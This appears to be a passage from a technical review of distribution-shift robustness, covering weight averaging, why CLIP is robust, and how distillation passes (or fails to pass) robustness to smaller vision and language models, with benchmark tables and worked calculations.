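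Averaging also helped on six other distribution shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photos. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of early and late versions of a model from fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Late versions are more often right at the first attempt, while early ones produce more varied solutions, and the averaged model keeps both strengths. This supports the idea that averaging can recover something lost in fine-tuning, but more varied solutions do not necessarily mean greater robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

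A developer can't average a distilled student's weights with its teacher's, because the smaller network has no matching set of weights. The developer could instead average the student's weights from before and after training on the task, but the method of Wortsman and colleagues requires a starting model that can already do the task to some extent, and a small pretrained model may not be able to.

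### Training data or generality

CLIP is more general than ImageNet models, but it was also trained on more images (400 million), with captions instead of category labels and a different loss. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences on robustness.

In one experiment on the effect of captions, the original Flickr text was recovered for 463,622 ImageNet photos. One set of models was trained on the photos with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photos with category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both sets were about equally accurate on out-of-distribution images, and far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP models, so captions added no robustness when the pictures were the same.

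Fang and colleagues then switched to different training images, about 15 million from Flickr. They trained a network on these images without any text, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of training images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions matter mainly because they make varied images easy to collect.

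The classifier without text is important here because it could only choose among ImageNet categories, yet it was about as robust as CLIP for its accuracy. That accuracy was low, however, and the experiment doesn't show that a classifier accurate enough to use would be as robust as CLIP in the same sense. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

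The quantity of training data alone doesn't seem to explain effective robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full dataset. The smaller subsets lowered the models' accuracy but didn't change their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One network trained on 300 million Google images, about 300 times as many as in ImageNet, was also no more robust than its accuracy predicted.

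A further objection is that effective robustness is measured against a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, which can mislead when the models being compared were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem. Suppose that models trained on photo collection A score 80% on A and 60% on B, and that models trained on B score 60% on A and 80% on B. If A is treated as in-distribution, and the line fitted to the models trained on A has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, a model with 60% on A should score about 36% on B. The models trained on B then appear to have 44 points of effective robustness. If B is treated as in-distribution instead, the models trained on A appear equally robust, although each group is only better on the collection it was trained on.

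CLIP's advantage may be partly of this kind, since it was not trained on ImageNet and its training pictures came from the web, which contains many drawings and paintings. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, and that such digits were almost absent from CLIP's training pictures. They suggest that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar data, rather than solving it, because its training data covers most of what it is tested on. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP is generally no more robust than standard models on shifts other than the natural ones.

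### Specialisation at a fixed size

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it less robust even when the model doesn't shrink. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on familiar data by 9.6 points but lowered its average accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points. The objection about baselines doesn't affect this result, because it compares raw scores for the same network before and after fine-tuning.

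Narrow training pictures seem to harm robustness more than a narrow task does, as the coverage view predicts. Taori and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 500, 250 or 125 ImageNet categories and tested them all on the same 125. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, so this is limited evidence, but it agrees with the result for the Flickr classifier. The gains from weight averaging also show that a specialist can keep much of what it learned from broad data if the developer changes the training method.

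Whether ordinary fine-tuning improves overall accuracy depends on the inputs. With the scores above, the fine-tuned CLIP model is more accurate than the original unless more than two thirds of the pictures come from sources like the five shifted sets. If the unfamiliar pictures all resemble ImageNet-A, the threshold falls to about 44%. The averaged model is more accurate than either at any mixture.

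A training setting can make a model much less robust while barely changing its accuracy on images like its training data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model with two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The two versions differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the less robust one.

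## Distilling robust vision models into small ones

Weight averaging can preserve much of a large model's robustness, but it can't make the model smaller. Transferring that robustness to a small model requires distillation, which researchers have tried with teachers ranging from ordinary ImageNet networks to CLIP.

### Plain distillation under two kinds of shift

In the ShiftKD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested more than 30 distillation methods, data treatments and training options on five datasets. Three mainly contain diversity shift. PACS, for example, contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and the test style is absent from training. The other two datasets contain correlation shift. ColorMNIST is a version of the coloured-digit test described earlier, and in CelebA-Blond, blond hair is correlated with gender in the training photos but not in the test set.

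The teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

| Dataset | Teacher | Same-size control | Plain distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.6 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| OfficeHome | 70.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| DomainNet | 38.8 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| CelebA-Blond | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| ColorMNIST | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.9 |
| Average | 57.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

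Distillation closed more than three quarters of the gap between the control and the teacher on PACS, but only about a quarter on OfficeHome. On ColorMNIST, all three models scored close to 10%, the score of a model that uses only colour. The teacher itself relied on this shortcut, as BERT-base did on HANS.

ResNet-18 also gained more from distillation than five other small networks did. Its average accuracy on PACS rose by 5.1 points, while the changes for the others ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.2.

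More elaborate methods, which also match the teacher's internal features or the relations between examples, rarely helped. None of the fifteen in the main comparison beat plain distillation's average by a tenth of a point or more, and three did worse than the control. Pretraining mattered far more. Without it, the distilled student's average on PACS fell from 81.1% to 38.2%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that soft labels and data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, help much less under shift. The best augmentation raised the student's average accuracy only from 56.3% to 57.3%, and adding random noise lowered it to 45.0%. But the accuracy tables cover only shifted data, so they don't show how much larger the gains would have been on familiar images. Results also differed between the two kinds of shift, which can't be seen in the average. The best augmentation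 added 2.4 points on PACS, while no augmentation brought accuracy on ColorMNIST above 14%.

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) interprets the benchmark results as "substantial degradation across the board". That seems overstated for plain distillation, which left the student only 1.5 points behind its teacher on average.

The benchmark also tests whether a more robust teacher produces a more robust student. The researchers trained a second teacher with a penalty for relying on cues whose link to the label varies between training environments. On ColorMNIST, this raised the teacher's accuracy from 23.8% to 26.6% and the student's from 10.3% to 11.4%. They infer that the teacher's robustness limits the student's. However, a better test needs a stronger teacher, because this one still misclassified almost three quarters of the digits and was hardly robust.

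### Learning from images that are hard for the teacher

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, used a large CLIP model as the teacher. Their students saw only ImageNet photos and altered versions of them. The alterations start from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. The method has four steps:

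1. A program changes a training photo slightly, in the direction that most increases CLIP's error on the correct label.
2. An image generator, VQGAN, translates the result into entries from a fixed visual vocabulary and rebuilds a picture from them. The aim is to turn pixel noise into something more like a natural change in appearance.
3. CLIP classifies the new picture, and the developer keeps it only if CLIP is still right.
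4. The student trains on the original photos with both the labels and CLIP's probabilities, and on the altered pictures with CLIP's probabilities alone.

If x is the original photo and x′ the altered picture, the student's loss is

CE(y, s(x)) + KL(t(x), s(x)) + KL(t(x′), s(x′))

CLIP's weights never change, so the developer can make the altered pictures once and reuse them. Training takes about twice the usual compute, compared with 3.5 times for DAT, a rival method that generates new adversarial pictures from the student as it trains.

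The main student was a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized image transformer. The control in the table used ordinary data augmentation. The fourth column shows a model trained on the altered pictures without CLIP's probabilities.

| Test | CLIP teacher | Control | Altered pictures only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.9 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
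| ImageNet-R | 87.7 | 39.5 | 51.7 | 65.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 61.6 | 29.2 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.2 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 31.8 |

The control matched CLIP on ImageNet but was far behind on the last three tests. The full method closed about half of that gap on renditions and sketches, and 28% on ImageNet-A. Slightly less than half of each gain came from the altered pictures, and the rest came from CLIP's probabilities.

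Distillation helped much more here than in the studies of language classifiers, where distilled models and controls scored about the same on shifted text. This is probably because those teachers learned the task from the same kind of data as their students, whereas CLIP's probabilities also reflect its much broader training data. Even with plain distillation on unaltered photos, a ViT-B/16 scored 51.5% on renditions, compared with 27.1% for a basic model trained without a teacher.

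Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Error on new data is at most the sum of the training error, the distance between the training and new data distributions, and a term for sample size. Adversarial images made from a broadly trained teacher should reduce that distance. But the theoretical result only limits how much the teacher's and student's adversarial images can differ in their distance from the test data. It does not prove which are closer, so the experiments are better evidence.

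To find out which teachers work best, they distilled several into a ResNet-34. Its accuracy on renditions was:

- 32.4% without a teacher;
- 38.7% with the best of three teachers trained on ImageNet;
- 42.5% with a CLIP model built on a ResNet-101;
- 46.0% with the larger CLIP model.

They conclude that the teacher's robustness matters most. The result supports this for natural shifts, although the teachers also differed in size and design. The gain came with a drop in the student's ImageNet accuracy, from 66.5% to 63.6%, when the larger CLIP model was the teacher. Averaged over all seven tests, that model's student was only 0.4 points ahead of the best student of an ImageNet teacher.

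The students also gained little where CLIP was weak. On photos with artificial snow, blur or noise, CLIP's error score was 60.2. The full method reduced the ViT-B/16's score only from 54.5 to 53.2, while DAT reached 44.7.

More recent work has tried to improve distillation from CLIP by changing what the student imitates. *CLIP-RD* (2026) adds relations between examples to the distillation loss and reports gains of 1.1 to 2.0 points over an earlier method on shifted versions of ImageNet.

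### Generating the missing examples

In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when whole groups are missing from the transfer set. In one experiment, a small student learned to tell women from men using only photos of young blond women and older men who weren't blond. The test photos contained every combination of age, hair colour and gender. In another, the student learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using training photos that showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land.

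The teacher was again a large CLIP model. It disagreed with the student on 828 of the bird test photos. Of these, 94% showed a bird against the background missing from its training photos, though such photos made up only half of the test set.

Distillation on such narrow data did not clearly improve the student, even though its teacher was excellent. On the worst-performing group of faces, the teacher scored 91.9%, the student 53.4%, and a model trained on the labels alone 57.8%. The difference between the student and the model trained on labels is within the variation between training runs. On BAR, a set of sports photos whose test images come from new kinds of places, the student scored 37.7% and the model trained on labels 38.4%.

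Their method, ConfiG, searches for images that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong. The developer first trains an auxiliary student on the real photos, so that it learns their shortcuts. An image generator then edits a real photo towards a different class, for example turning an older, dark-haired man into a woman. Finally, a program adjusts the generated image to minimise

s(x)_y² + (1 − t(x)_y)²

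where the two terms use the student's and the teacher's confidence in the new class y. If the teacher's confidence is 0.95 and the student's is 0.9, the total is about 0.81. If the student's confidence falls to 0.2 and the teacher's stays the same, the total is about 0.04. The search therefore favours an image that is clearly a woman to the teacher but has the hair or age that the student associates with men. The final student trains on a mixture of real and generated images.

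The developer doesn't have to identify the shortcut beforehand, an advantage over Kannangara and Dutta's text rewrites, which targeted known shortcuts. But the teacher must not rely on the shortcut, and the generator must be able to produce images of the missing cases.

| Test | Teacher | Distilled on real photos | Distilled with ConfiG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, worst group | 91.9 | 53.4 | 88.2 |
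| Birds, worst group | 93.8 | 13.0 | 39.5 |
| Birds, all groups | 96.9 | 56.5 | 73.4 |
| Sports in new places | 95.7 | 37.7 | 58.7 |

ConfiG almost closed the gap between student and teacher on faces but left large gaps on birds and sports. Standard augmentation sometimes helped just as much. On the sports photos, standard automatic augmentation raised the student to 61.7% without any generated images, and adding ConfiG raised it to 69.8%. On the worst group of birds, the best combination reached 53.1%, more than 40 points behind the teacher.

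### A pathology model that resists changes of scanner

In the experiments so far, the student usually performed worse than its teacher. A model for analysing tissue images may be an exception. Hospitals use different chemical stains and scanners, so two images of the same tissue can look quite different. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) warn that large pathology models tend to learn these technical differences along with the biology. Their training rewards them for capturing any difference between images, whatever its cause.

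In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) distilled one of these large models into H0-mini, which has 86 million weights. They tested it on PLISM, a dataset of the same tissue prepared with several stains and imaged on several scanners. They report that H0-mini was significantly more robust to these changes than other leading models, and that it ranked third and fifth on two public benchmarks of ordinary performance.

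*DistillPath* (2026) reports a later test of H0-mini on 8,139 small tissue images from PLISM. Given an image, the test checks whether the model's features place another image of the same piece of tissue among the ten closest matches. H0-mini succeeded about 80% of the time when only the scanner changed, 22% when only the stain changed, and 11% when both changed. All three rates are far above chance, but H0-mini's robustness to stain changes is clearly limited, even if other models do worse.

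The result shows that a small student can be more robust than larger models, at least by this measure, but not that distillation is the reason, because H0-mini and the models it was compared with also differ in their training data and methods. A smaller network may also have less capacity to encode the fine technical details that its teacher learned. A same-size control would help to separate these explanations. Stable features also don't guarantee correct diagnoses, which depend on the classifier that a hospital builds on top of them.

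Data can address the problem more directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) recommends using matched images of the same tissue to improve large pathology models after pretraining. Because the tissue is the same, the model can learn from these images which differences to ignore.

### Worst-case shift

Adversarial examples are an extreme kind of distribution shift. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) found that a student trained on unaltered images could inherit its teacher's resistance to them. A teacher with 44.5% accuracy under attack produced a student with 38.2%. When the student was instead trained to match the teacher's answers while itself under attack, it reached 50.2%, surpassing its teacher. Another teacher had 45.8% accuracy under attack, but its student, trained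 on unaltered images, had only 5.5%.

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared teachers for the same small student. A teacher with 73.7% accuracy under attack produced a student with 44.1%, while one with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%. The teacher's size didn't explain the pattern.

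Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. All 60 models of the smallest design misclassified the same 8,979 images under attack, compared with 1,559 for the largest design.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the student can't detect the feature that decides between them, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. Training changes the student's score for an answer in proportion to t − s, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher also gives 0.5, the score doesn't change. If the teacher gives 0.99, the difference is 0.49 every time the image comes up, and the student can reduce it only by memorising accidental details of that image.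 An attacker can then exploit those details on other images. Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network that they deliberately made unable to detect one feature.

The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student can't learn. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and is zero for a completely certain prediction and about 2.3 for an even spread over ten classes. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 40.7% accuracy under attack when the teacher's entropy on these images was 0.06, and 50.6% when it was 1.88. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same, at 84.3% and 85.1%. Across a larger collection of teachers, entropy on these images predicted the student's robustness well, whereas the teacher's own robustness was negatively correlated with the student's.

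The correlation across teachers could be due to other differences between them, but the 2025 paper includes a more direct test. When Lee and Chung made one teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in the correct labels, the student's behaviour under attack became less stable.

These findings come from small images and adversarial attacks, so they don't show that an uncertain teacher is better for natural distribution shifts. They may still help explain why the ResNet-34 lost accuracy on ImageNet when it imitated the larger CLIP model, since CLIP may rely on features that such a small network can't represent.

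### When broader data is enough

Broader data works best when the teacher is already robust to the shift and the added images break the correlation between the shortcut and the label. ConfiG's generated faces met both conditions, and the student came within four points of its teacher on the worst group. More images would not have helped the ColorMNIST student in the same way, because its teacher would have labelled most of them by colour.

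A better teacher may also make little difference until the training data are broader. When Popp and colleagues replaced a teacher that scored 95.7% on the sports photos with one that scored 59.6%, the score of the student trained on real photos fell only from 37.7% to 36.7%. On the faces, however, a weaker teacher lowered the student's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 38.4%, so the teacher can matter even when the data are narrow.

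The student's capacity sets another limit. Popp and colleagues also trained two sizes of student on 100 ImageNet classes that have known shortcuts. They scored how well each student could tell photos of an object from photos that contained only the misleading cue. The smaller student scored 54.1 with real photos and 62.4 with ConfiG's generated images. The larger one scored 68.6 without generated images and 75.5 with them. In this experiment, using a moderately larger student raised the score more than giving the small one broader data, though doing both worked best. Even then, the student scored 10 points below the teacher's 85.5, as the brittleness view predicts.

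The operator of the factory's vision service could apply the same idea without an image generator. They could save the unlabelled camera images, run the teacher on them overnight, and add those on which the teacher and student disagree to the next transfer set. This would target shifts that occur in the factory, but only after they have appeared in the student's inputs, and it would miss every image that both models get wrong in the same way.

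## Small generative models distilled for one kind of task

A small model that writes out its answers can learn one kind of task by imitating a teacher's worked solutions. In an early example, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Yao Fu and colleagues distilled GPT-3.5's solutions to maths word problems into models with at most 11 billion parameters. The students became much better at multi-step arithmetic but lost some of their general ability. Fu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a large model can spread its capacity over many tasks but a small one does better on a single task if the developer concentrates its capacity there.

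An operator who only wants a maths solver may not mind if the student loses unrelated abilities, but it is more serious if the student can't solve maths problems that look unlike its training problems. Later studies have measured this, with very different results.

### How one wrong step leads to another

A generative model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, so its own mistakes become part of its input. A student trained on fixed teacher text learns to continue passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the student's text departs from anything the teacher would have written, the training data offer little guidance and further errors become more likely. The student can therefore face out-of-distribution inputs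 even when the question is familiar.

Suppose that at each token the student has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake the teacher would not make, and that in the worst case every later token is wrong too. A 500-token solution will then contain about 107 wrong tokens on average, and a 1,000-token solution about 368, so doubling the length more than triples the average number of wrong tokens. If the student recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

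On-policy distillation tries to teach this recovery by having the teacher score the student's own text. Training reduces KL(s ‖ t), averaged over the positions in that text. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student chose and adjusts its probability in proportion to

log t(token) − log s(token)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the result is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. With 0.05 from the teacher and 0.5 from the student, the result is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely.

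This takes more compute than training on fixed text, because the student has to keep generating new solutions and the teacher has to score them. It also assumes that the teacher's scores are reliable on text it would never have generated.

Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise called DISCORD, which uses fixed teacher text but gives each token a weight of

s / (s + t)

where s and t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give it. A token with s = 0.3 and t = 0.6 gets a weight of one third, while a token with s = 0.01 and t = 0.9 gets about 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the parts of the teacher's solution that the student might plausibly have written.

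### Familiar and unfamiliar charts

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on questions about charts, which require a model to read values from an image and often calculate with them. The teacher had 8 billion parameters and the students had 2 billion, and all came from Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text. Some students imitated teacher solutions that reached the right answer, and others learned on-policy.

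The researchers trained the students only on ChartQA questions, then tested them on other ChartQA questions and on two benchmarks not used in training, CharXiv and ChartQAPro. The table gives accuracy after training on 3,000 questions, averaged over four runs.

| Test | Untrained student | Fixed teacher text | On-policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (familiar) | 66.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
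| CharXiv | 25.8 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 41.2 |
| ChartQAPro | 27.6 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 40.6 |

A student's gain over its starting point and its remaining distance from the teacher are different quantities, and one way to relate them is

share of gap closed = (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

Training on fixed text closed 98% of the gap between the small model and the large one on ChartQA, but only 20% on CharXiv and 38% on ChartQAPro. On-policy training closed 89%, 19% and 35% on the same benchmarks. The small model was still more than 12 points behind on CharXiv, so a developer who looked only at ChartQA could wrongly conclude that it can replace the large one.

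None of these students scored lower on the unfamiliar benchmarks than before training, so at least on charts they did not suffer the loss that Fu and colleagues described. They are more brittle than the teacher in that their accuracy falls further between ChartQA and the other two benchmarks, but this is because training raised their ChartQA scores much more than the others. The unfamiliar benchmarks are also hard for the teacher, whose accuracy fell by more than half on them.

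Training on more questions of the same kind did not help much. On-policy students scored 28.8% on CharXiv after training on 100 ChartQA questions and 28.7% after 3,000. The coverage view would predict this, since the extra questions came from the same collection. The training also left the image-reading part of the network unchanged, so the students may have learned to reason and present answers better without getting better at reading charts.

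The feedback during on-policy training fits that explanation. In the first ten steps, the final line containing the answer accounted for 1.3 times as much of the disagreement between student and teacher as its length would suggest. Over the next ten steps, the ratio fell to 0.42. The student apparently learned quickly how to end a solution. But the two models can agree on a number they have both misread, so the measure doesn't show whether the student's reading of the charts improved.

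The study did not train a same-size model on the same questions without a teacher, so it is hard to say whether imitation or the narrow set of questions limited the gains. On ChartQA, students of a larger teacher with 32 billion parameters scored 81.2% after 300 questions, compared with 82.6% for students of the usual teacher. A model from the same family with 4 billion parameters scored 83.6% without distillation. A developer who can run a slightly larger model may therefore not need distillation to reach the teacher's level on familiar questions.

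On-policy training had only a small advantage over training on fixed text. With 100 training questions, it led by 3.0 points on CharXiv, but in the other seven comparisons on unfamiliar charts the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. On ChartQA itself, it led by 2.7 points with 300 questions, but the lead shrank to 1.1 points when the researchers chose a better training length for the fixed-text students.

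### A teacher that doesn't finish

On-policy training did much worse on geometry problems. The teacher reached an answer in 99% of its chart solutions, but in only 78% of its geometry solutions within the 1,536-token limit. Yang and colleagues trained students on 900 geometry problems, and the fixed text again included only correct teacher solutions. The untrained student scored 36.6% and the teacher 57.0%. Students trained on the fixed text reached 48.1%, which closed more than half the gap, while on-policy students reached 40.2%.

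Most of this difference came from unfinished solutions. The fixed-text students reached an answer 76% of the time. The on-policy students did so 63% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained student. Problems that only one method finished accounted for 6.6 of the 7.9 points. Out of 500 solutions, raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the number left unfinished from 120 to 50 for the fixed-text students, but only from 186 to 168 for the on-policy students. Many of the on-policy students' solutions evidently needed more than a slightly higher limit to finish.

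On-policy training could also undo what a student had already learned. After further on-policy training, the fixed-text students' share of finished solutions fell from 76% to 62%.

To find out why, the researchers had the teacher take over the on-policy students' solutions partway through. When it took over after the first 256 tokens, it reached an answer in 34% of the solutions the students had left unfinished and 90% of those they had finished. When it took over unfinished solutions at the point where the student had hit the length limit, it reached an answer in only 3%, even with 512 more tokens. At every position in the unfinished solutions, the teacher assigned a probability below 0.1% to stopping.

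The student's rambling text was unfamiliar input for the teacher too, and the teacher continued it. On-policy training then rewarded the student for doing the same. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the unfinished problems may have been harder for both models. Five changes to the on-policy method, including one that excluded unfinished solutions from the loss, failed to fix the problem.

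Training on fixed text lets a developer remove bad examples first. Students trained on every teacher solution scored 44.5%. Keeping only solutions that reached an answer, right or wrong, raised the score to 47.3%, close to the 48.1% from keeping only correct solutions. A developer who prefers on-policy training should check how the teacher performs on the student's text, since a teacher that does well on its own solutions may not perform well there.

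### Students that share their teacher's starting point

On-policy distillation looks much more general in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained students on short English maths problems and tested them on Chinese problems and on long chains of problems in which later parts depend on earlier answers. Some students approached their teachers' accuracy on all of these, and one with 14 billion parameters clearly surpassed its teacher on the long chains.

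The students that did best had what Li and colleagues call same-origin teachers, which usually started as the same model as the student and were then trained further, often by reinforcement learning on maths. Students with cross-origin teachers, which started as a different model, mostly improved on the kind of problem they had trained on. One 7-billion-parameter student learned much less from a stronger cross-origin teacher than from a weaker same-origin one, and hardly improved on the long chains.

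The researchers compared the student's 16 most likely next tokens with the teacher's. With a same-origin teacher, the two lists overlapped more at the start, and the overlap grew during training. With a cross-origin teacher, the overlap stayed flat or fell, although training minimised the same divergence. The researchers infer that a same-origin student moves towards its teacher's behaviour as a whole, while a cross-origin student matches its teacher mainly on the training problems.

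This is encouraging for developers who want to pass one model's extra training on to another copy of it, but less so for those who want a smaller model. The student and teacher in each same-origin pair were the same size, so the student had the capacity to do what the teacher did. A large teacher and a small student will normally be cross-origin, as in the chart experiment, where the gains on unfamiliar data were also modest.

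A student can still make broader gains when its teacher has a different origin. An 8-billion-parameter student of such a teacher, four times its size, improved clearly on maths problems in English and Chinese and on long-chain problems, but barely changed on programming tasks. Maths skills can therefore carry over to a new language or longer problems without carrying over to another subject.

Same-origin students often improved at programming after training only on maths questions, provided that the teacher was better at programming than they were. This transfer across subjects can also harm a student when the teacher is worse. One teacher began as a copy of the student and became weaker at science after training on maths alone. Training with this teacher lowered the student's science score below its starting point, even when all the training questions were about science. A student can therefore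 inherit the trade-off that Fu and colleagues observed from its teacher, including in subjects that the developer did not intend to change.

Problem difficulty mattered little. Li and colleagues trained some students only on problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts, and others only on problems that it had solved every time. Both groups reached nearly the same accuracy. Even grade-school word problems produced over 80% of the improvement that a broad mixture did on tests that included competition maths, though the mixture was still best overall.

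Unsolved problems did no harm here, although unfinished ones did a lot of harm on the geometry task. One likely reason is that these models had room for at least 40,000 tokens, compared with 1,536 for geometry. A teacher's solution can contain many sensible steps even if the final answer is wrong, but a solution that never ends gives the student no useful example of how to finish.

### Gains that depend on the baseline

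A student's gain from training also depends on how well the untrained student is prompted. Zhang and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter teacher to work through each problem in five stages, from understanding it to checking the answer, and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the correct solutions. They also gave the untrained student the same five-stage prompt. In the table, MATH500 resembles the training problems, while the other three tests contain competition-style problems from outside the training data.

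| Test | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, five-stage prompt | Fixed text | Fixed text with DISCORD | On-policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (familiar) | 42.6 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.2 | 29.8 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| Omni-Math | 17.5 | 28.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| AMC23 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |

Ordinary training on fixed text appears to have raised the MATH500 score by 15.4 points compared with the plain prompt. It scored 2.2 points lower than the five-stage prompt, and also did worse than that prompt on two of the three unfamiliar tests. The student seemed to learn mostly a way of working that it could already follow when prompted.

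On-policy training and DISCORD both improved on the better prompt. On-policy training closed 28% of the remaining gap to the teacher on MATH500 and about 25% on average across the unfamiliar tests. These students did not show the sharp contrast between familiar and unfamiliar problems seen with charts, but they remained well short of the teacher on both. DISCORD's five-point lead on AMC23 is weak evidence because it amounts to only two of the test's 40 problems.

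Learning from its own text also helped a student beyond its training data in Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, returns text but no token probabilities, so it can't score a student's text in the usual way. They trained another network, the discriminator, to give the teacher's response to a prompt a higher score than the student's. If those scores are D_t and D_s, the discriminator's loss is

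−log σ(D_t − D_s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the teacher's is higher by 2. The student's own score serves as its reward, so it learns to write responses that the discriminator can't easily distinguish from the teacher's. Both networks have to keep learning. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began to write extremely long responses after about 300 steps, which earned high rewards but no longer resembled the teacher's.

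The students trained on 200,000 conversations from a public chat service. GPT-4o scored their responses to new prompts from that service and to prompts from three other collections. Training a 3-billion-parameter student to imitate fixed text closed 29% of the gap to the teacher on the chat service's prompts, but only 4% on average on the other collections. The discriminator method closed about half the gap on both sets of prompts. The fixed-text student may have copied too much of the teacher's wording. In a comparison of 14-billion-parameter students, the one trained on fixed text shared more short word sequences with the teacher but received lower scores.

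These scores call for some caution because GPT-4o rated the 14-billion-parameter student above GPT-5-Chat on all four collections, which suggests that the scores may not capture everything that makes the larger model useful. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which saved version of each student to report. Human judges preferred the discriminator method in most comparisons, but they saw only prompts like those used in training. The shift was also fairly mild, since all four collections contain general requests to an assistant. A student trained on such varied conversations has seen a much wider range of data than one trained only on ChartQA.

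### Broader training and perplexity

Distillation can help more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text when the training data are broad. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* applied distillation during pretraining. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. It was then tested on similar pages and on eleven other collections, including computer code, legal judgments and news.

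They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Compared with a control model of the same size trained on the same data in the same order, distillation improved perplexity by up to 4.3% on the familiar pages and by up to 8.9% on average on the unfamiliar collections. The improvement therefore came from the teacher's probabilities.

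The student was still far behind its best teachers. The 8.9% gain came from an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens. On the unfamiliar collections, the control had an average perplexity of 15.7 and this teacher had 10.6. A gain of 8.9% would bring the student to roughly 14.3, closing just over a quarter of the gap. On the familiar pages, the same teacher improved the student by 4.2%, closing about an eighth of the gap.

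Distillation could improve results on unfamiliar text even when the teacher was no better than the student. With a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, distillation made perplexity 3.2% worse on familiar pages but 1.4% better on unfamiliar collections. A small teacher can't supply knowledge that a larger student lacks the way a strong one can, but its soft targets may have kept the student from fitting the training pages too closely.

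These results show that imitating a teacher does not inherently make a student less robust. They are weaker evidence about a student that learns a single task, because it sees a much narrower range of text during distillation.
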